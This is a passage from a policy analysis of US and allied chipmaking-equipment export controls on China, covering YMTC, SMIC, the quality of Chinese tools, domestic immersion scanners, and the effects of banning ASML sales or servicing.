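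YMTC still suffered from the supply cut. It could not get American tools it had already paid for (Tom's Hardware, *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools*), and American companies stopped servicing the machines it had. Its share of the world market rose from under 1% in 2020 to more than 5% by 2023, but growth faltered in the second half of that year, according to 3DTested (*China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*). DIGITIMES put the share below 5% in the second quarter of 2025 (*US sanctions push YMTC's NAND share below 5% in 2Q25*, reposted by NewMaxx, 2025).

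A year later, the research firm Counterpoint put YMTC's share of world flash shipments at 14%, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). The 5% and 14% figures can't measure the same thing. YMTC's shipments grew by 22% over that year, so the world market would have had to shrink by more than half for its share to rise that much. If the market didn't shrink, YMTC must already have had at least 11% of shipments in mid-2025. The 5% figure may measure revenue instead of shipments. Either way, YMTC's recovery probably began well before 2026.

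YMTC has also advanced its technology and now mass-produces flash memory chips with 267 layers, more than twice the 128 at which US rules start to classify them as advanced. Its revenue doubled in the first quarter of 2026, but shipments grew far more slowly, so much of the increase came from high memory prices.

YMTC's third fab is due to start operating late this year. More than half of its tools are Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*, which draws on three people who spoke to Reuters. The fab should produce 50,000 wafers a month in 2027 and eventually 100,000, compared with 200,000 at the first two fabs together. *Innovation under Pressure* says the new fab will reportedly use only domestic tools. That is hard to believe because YMTC still depends on imported lithography tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

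Flash memory is also the easiest kind of advanced chip to make with Chinese tools. Manufacturers improve it by stacking more layers, so they can keep the same lithography from one generation to the next. The difficult step is etching narrow holes through a stack 7 to 10 micrometres thick, and the Chinese toolmaker AMEC has worked on this for about a decade. Processor manufacturers have to print finer lines, the task at which Chinese tools are weakest.

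### SMIC's most advanced fabs, since 2022

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips at two fabs in Shanghai, known as SN1 and SN2. Since October 2022, American companies have been unable to send them any equipment or engineers, while Dutch and Japanese companies have kept supplying and servicing them. Because the fabs lost ordinary American cleaning, etching and implanting tools as well as specialised ones, they are the closest thing to a test of withholding node-agnostic tools from advanced production.

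SMIC's production grew even after supply was cut. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates that SN1 probably reached its full capacity of 35,000 wafers a month in 2025, and that SMIC has enough ASML scanners to match that capacity at SN2. SMIC is filling the remaining gaps in its equipment with Japanese and Chinese tools. It also developed its N+3 process after the cut-off, though TSMC had advanced much faster at the same stage.

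The cut-off may have done harm despite this growth, since SMIC might well have grown faster with American tools. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy holds in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* that equipment controls have significantly set back China's AI chipmaking. The damage would show most clearly in yield, because American inspection tools are hard to replace, but the yield data are unreliable. *Innovation under Pressure* uses an estimate that assumes 30 good AI dies per wafer, which implies a 50% yield, but elsewhere reports fewer than ten out of about sixty, which implies less than 17%.

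| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC | SMIC's advanced fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | American tools and service; ASML's engineers | American tools and service | American tools and service |
| Kept | Some Chinese tools | Dutch, Japanese and Chinese tools | Dutch, Japanese and Chinese tools |
| Output afterwards | Expansion stopped | Faltered, then grew | Grew, with low yields |
| Technology afterwards | Joint research stopped | Reached 267 layers | Went from N+2 to N+3 |
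| Other changes | Criminal charges; loss of UMC | Years of preparation; memory boom | Stockpiled tools; strong demand from Huawei |

Of the three companies, only Jinhua came to a halt. It was also the only one to lose ASML's support, which fits the view that scanners are the tools China can't do without. But Jinhua was also the only one without its own chipmaking process. No established Chinese chipmaker has yet lost its supply of immersion scanners while keeping everything else, so nobody has observed the result the MATCH Act's supporters expect.

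Washington has since cut off American tools elsewhere in China. CXMT has had no access to them since January 2025, according to *Innovation under Pressure*, but it is still building a packaging plant for HBM. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) reported that in April 2026, Commerce told American toolmakers to stop supplying two Hua Hong plants that it suspected of preparing to make advanced chips. Hua Hong may be able to replace the tools with Chinese or other foreign ones, according to *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*.

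### Other foreign suppliers

YMTC and SMIC replaced American tools partly with Japanese and Dutch ones, so their recovery doesn't show what Chinese tools could do alone. An investor in YMTC told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company would buy a Chinese tool if a usable one existed, then look for a foreign tool from outside the US, and develop one with a supplier only if it found neither.

The quotation appears in Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The report also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found that non-American companies selling to Chinese chip firms earned more after the US restricted those firms. Industry sources told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American parts from its machines to escape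 US jurisdiction. Applied Materials and another American toolmaker, Onto Innovation, helped pay for the report, so its sources had a grievance. But the sales data that the House Select Committee collected show much the same pattern.

Japan has several strong makers of etching, cleaning and deposition tools, but Nikon is its only maker of immersion lithography scanners. @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous engineer, considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's but says advanced fabs still won't buy them. A fab adjusts its whole process to one maker's machines, so it has little reason to switch to Nikon while ASML will sell to it. A Dutch ban without a Japanese one would give Chinese fabs a strong reason to switch, and could bring Nikon customers it has failed to win by competing.

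### How good Chinese tools are, type by type

Published figures for China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment vary widely. For 2023, Reinsch and colleagues give 40%, up from 21% the year before. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), their colleague Gregory Allen gives 9.6% by value and cites a Bernstein estimate of 15%. Chinese companies won 47% of the machinery tenders from Chinese contract chipmakers in the first eight months of 2023. But tenders may leave out many of the most expensive foreign machines, and in any count of machines, a cleaning tool counts the same as a scanner that costs many times more.

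DIGITIMES puts the share of Chinese-made tools at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. The article describes this as a share of the equipment in use, but it more likely refers to new purchases, because a stock of machines built up over decades can't change that fast. All the series that cover more than one year show rapid growth, but none of them measures how much of an advanced production line Chinese tools could fill.

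The differences between types of tool are more informative. The table combines figures and judgements from Tom's Hardware, Reinsch and colleagues, and *Innovation under Pressure*.

| Tool type | Position of Chinese makers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and resist removal | Meet about half of China's needs | Few reported |
| Etching | In volume use for flash memory and DRAM | Short record in advanced logic |
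| Deposition | Supply YMTC and other large fabs | Atomic-layer tools, where the Dutch company ASM leads |
| Inspection and measurement | Probably about 25% of the Chinese market | Few small suppliers |
| Ion implantation | Behind most other types in 2024 | Little evidence of use in advanced fabs |
| Lithography, all types | About 18% of the Chinese market | Immersion scanners only now entering production |
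| EUV lithography | None on sale | Prototype only |

The 25% for inspection is a guess, because the article prints the number as 255. The 18% for lithography is probably mostly simpler machines. The Chinese company AMIES had delivered 500 lithography machines by August 2025, but its main business is packaging, where features are far larger than on the chips.

China has had its greatest success in etching. At the end of 2024, AMEC had more than 5,000 etch chambers installed, and Naura has reported 3,000. One machine usually contains several chambers. Naura supplies etchers for flash memory with more than 300 layers. It has also installed etchers on a 14 nm logic line and is testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line. If those tests succeed, a country-wide ban on foreign etchers would do little to limit 7 nm production, although the most specialised etchers might still be worth restricting.

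### From a working machine to one a fab can rely on

A toolmaker can show that its machine works by processing a few good wafers. A fab also needs to know whether the thousandth wafer matches the first, whether two machines of the same model give the same result, how often they break down, and how soon spare parts arrive. The toolmaker can learn most of this only by running machines in a working fab, but a fab with a choice won't risk valuable wafers on an unproven machine. Two industry leaders have had to urge Chinese fabs to try domestic tools, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip tools on production lines*.

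Export bans limit which tools a fab can buy, and Beijing now does too. According to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), chipmakers that add capacity must buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese companies. The government hasn't published the rule. Tom's Hardware reports that officials check procurement tenders, usually reject applications that fall short, and regard 50% as a minimum. They grant waivers for advanced lines where no Chinese tool exists.

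Some fabs buy Chinese tools to get a building permit, so Chinese toolmakers' rising market share is weaker evidence of quality than it used to be. Industry sources told Reinsch and colleagues that sourcing targets can take priority over yield. But Chinese toolmakers are now undercutting one another enough to shrink their profit margins. That suggests fabs can choose among several Chinese suppliers for many of these tools, and such competition usually improves a product.

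### Chinese immersion scanners

China has long been behind schedule in building its own immersion scanners. A 2015 government plan called for domestic production before 2025. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was supposed to finish its first scanner for 28 nm chips in late 2022 but, according to *Innovation under Pressure*, delivered it to SMIC only in the summer of 2025. SMIC has also been testing a scanner from another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, which is half-owned by the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware judged that machine years away from volume manufacturing.

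Three months later, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. It was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, according to Li (2026), *China's DUV shock*. ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days.

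China's planned output is closer to what Li calls "limited production" than to "mass production". Sterling reported that China plans to make five of the scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. Five machines can't explain why China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% to 14% in a quarter, though TNW's *ASML shares fell 6.5%* suggested from that drop that Chinese fabs might already be finding other suppliers. ASML's Chinese sales more than doubled in the following quarter.

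Even so, a few mediocre scanners could help China produce AI chips without printing any 7 nm layers themselves. If China completes all 25 on time and each does half the work of an ASML machine, they could take over 28 nm layers from about a dozen ASML scanners, freeing those for 7 nm work. At 20,000 wafers a year each, the middle figure used earlier for SMIC, those dozen scanners would support another 20,000 wafers a month. The Chinese machines would have to be reliable enough for a 28 nm fab to depend on, and no published data show that they are.

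Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to make immersion scanners in high volume in two to five years, but to have no viable EUV alternative within a decade. They compared patents on lasers and light sources and placed China roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Patents are a reasonable guide to how far research has got, but a much weaker guide to whether a company can make lenses, moving stages and software work together to within a nanometre or two, thousands of times a day. SMEE's three-year delay is a reason to favour the later half of UBS's range.

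The engineer @lithos_graphein rejects even a forecast of 2030 and expects the programme to fail as earlier ones have. The engineer's best evidence is Nikon, which has a good scanner and decades of experience but still can't win advanced customers. However, Nikon has to persuade fabs that can buy from ASML, while a Chinese state company can rely on political support and on customers who fear losing ASML as a supplier. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that Chinese buyers may face a choice of "this or nothing".

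China would still depend on foreign materials even if it had its own scanners. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography, according to James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Japan supplies most of the rest, so it would keep some influence over Chinese chipmaking even if ASML lost its own.

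### Whether bans speed up replacement

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Reinsch and colleagues described in 2024 how export controls have this effect. For years Beijing had wanted Chinese fabs to buy Chinese tools, and the fabs had largely ignored it because American tools were better. The controls made American suppliers unreliable, which gave the fabs a commercial reason to do what the government wanted.

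According to *Innovation under Pressure*, once YMTC, CXMT and SMIC couldn't buy American etchers, they had to use AMEC's and Naura's in production, which gave the two toolmakers experience they would otherwise have waited years to get. The article predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to operate with half its tools made in China, even without state support.

Allen replies that Beijing's programme predates the American controls. The 2015 plan already set targets for most kinds of equipment, with EUV due before 2030, and a 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast before the 2022 controls and slightly more slowly after them. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment without any American export controls to prompt it. The 2022 rules also deprived Chinese toolmakers of American components and advice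 that had helped them improve.

Both sides are partly right, because they are explaining different decisions. Allen has good evidence that Beijing would have paid for a domestic industry even without controls. He does not show that the fabs would have bought its products, and he accepts that controls made companies keener to buy them. His example of YMTC supports Reinsch on this point. YMTC began replacing its suppliers in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, because it had just seen Jinhua collapse and the threat of a ban was enough to make it act.

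That weakens the case for leaving older tools unrestricted now. Chinese fabs already expect further restrictions, so they no longer assume that a tool on sale today will always be available. For cleaning and etching tools, the 50% rule would push fabs towards Chinese suppliers even if Washington repealed every control. But officials still grant waivers for tools that China can't make, such as scanners. A ban on scanners would therefore add real pressure to switch to Chinese suppliers, which makes ASML's warning more convincing for scanners than for other tools.

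The history of Chinese scanners doesn't support @lithos_graphein's argument that exporting some immersion scanners will keep Chinese rivals out of the market forever. Aishengna started within weeks of the first Dutch restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions encouraged it, but it developed its scanner during the years when China was buying the NXT:1980i in record numbers.

Faster replacement also has to be weighed against the scanners a ban denies China in the meantime. Suppose a ban begins in 2027 and brings forward volume production of Chinese scanners from 2031 to 2029. For two years China can buy no scanners and makes only a few. After 2029 it has its own, but without the ban it would have had ASML's all along. So the ban never leaves China with more scanners of this class than it would otherwise have had. With the faster schedule, the West loses ASML's Chinese market and the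 ability to threaten a cut-off later.

In one important case, however, a ban would leave China better off than if the older NXT:1980i had stayed on sale. If the ban pushed Chinese companies into making scanners better than that model, they could sell fabs the class of machine that the Netherlands already withholds. This would take considerably longer than copying the NXT:1980i, but it is the outcome that advocates of a ban have most reason to fear.

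### What would happen if ASML stopped servicing its scanners

Scanners depend on their maker more than most chipmaking tools do, because ASML supplies the parts, the software and the engineers who know how to restore a machine's accuracy. Supporters of ending this service expect China's production to decline as the machines wear out. Bernstein's analysts thought only that the original MATCH Act, which would have ended servicing at many fabs as well as sales of scanners, could cap advanced production at its current level.

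YMTC and SMIC provide the best available evidence of what happens when chipmaking tools lose official support. Their American etching and deposition tools have had none for four years, yet both companies have expanded, so the prediction of decline has so far been wrong for those tools. Reinsch and colleagues report that leading Chinese chipmakers such as YMTC work with local toolmakers to obtain replacement parts.

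This precedent is only a partial guide to scanners, which are much harder to maintain than etchers. A scanner's lenses have to stay aligned to within nanometres, and its laser needs specialised parts. China could take parts from some scanners to keep others running. If it started with roughly 350 and stripped a tenth of those remaining each year, it would still have about 255 after three years and 207 after five, more than SMIC's planned 7 nm lines need even in the unfavourable case. This assumes that the salvaged parts are not worn out and that Chinese engineers can install them well.

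Advanced production would probably suffer before the machines stopped working, because multi-patterning tolerates less overlay error than a 28 nm process does. But if China's government wanted AI chips, it could move the best machines to the 7 nm lines and leave mature fabs with the rest. Ending service might then reduce China's output of ordinary chips first. No one knows how fast this would happen, because no large fleet of immersion scanners has ever had to run without its maker's support.

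@lithos_graphein's main objection is that withdrawal would hand the fleet to China. The engineer values it at more than $25 billion and argues that Aishengna would be free to service the machines and take them apart. The machines also generate data that their owners can't see and that ASML uses to improve its designs. The engineer believes a Chinese company with access to that data could make the scanners that China is now forbidden to buy.

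The part of this argument about taking machines apart is weak, because China already owns the scanners and its government could sacrifice one for study today. Allen writes that Chinese companies reverse-engineer Western tools aggressively, and Chinese engineers have reportedly used parts from older ASML machines in their EUV prototype. Yet owning hundreds of scanners hasn't let China copy them quickly, and an engineer who knows the shape of a lens still has to learn how to polish one.

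The data are a more serious concern. *Innovation under Pressure* concludes that ASML's real advantage in EUV is making a whole machine work together, by tracking how each part drifts and correcting for it. A competitor would learn a good deal about how to do this from the records of 350 immersion scanners in daily use. It is unclear how much a Chinese company could read, since ASML controls the software and might be able to lock or erase the records before leaving. Anyone who proposes to end servicing should first find out how much would remain readable.

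These objections apply much less to ending sales than to ending service. ASML could stop delivering scanners to China while its engineers kept servicing the ones already there. The engineers would keep the machines' data from competitors and would probably notice if a scanner moved to another fab. The Dutch government could still withdraw the engineers from a fab that made advanced chips. A licence requirement for servicing, like the one in the December drafts, would allow this, but if all servicing had already ended, the government could no longer threaten to withdraw it.
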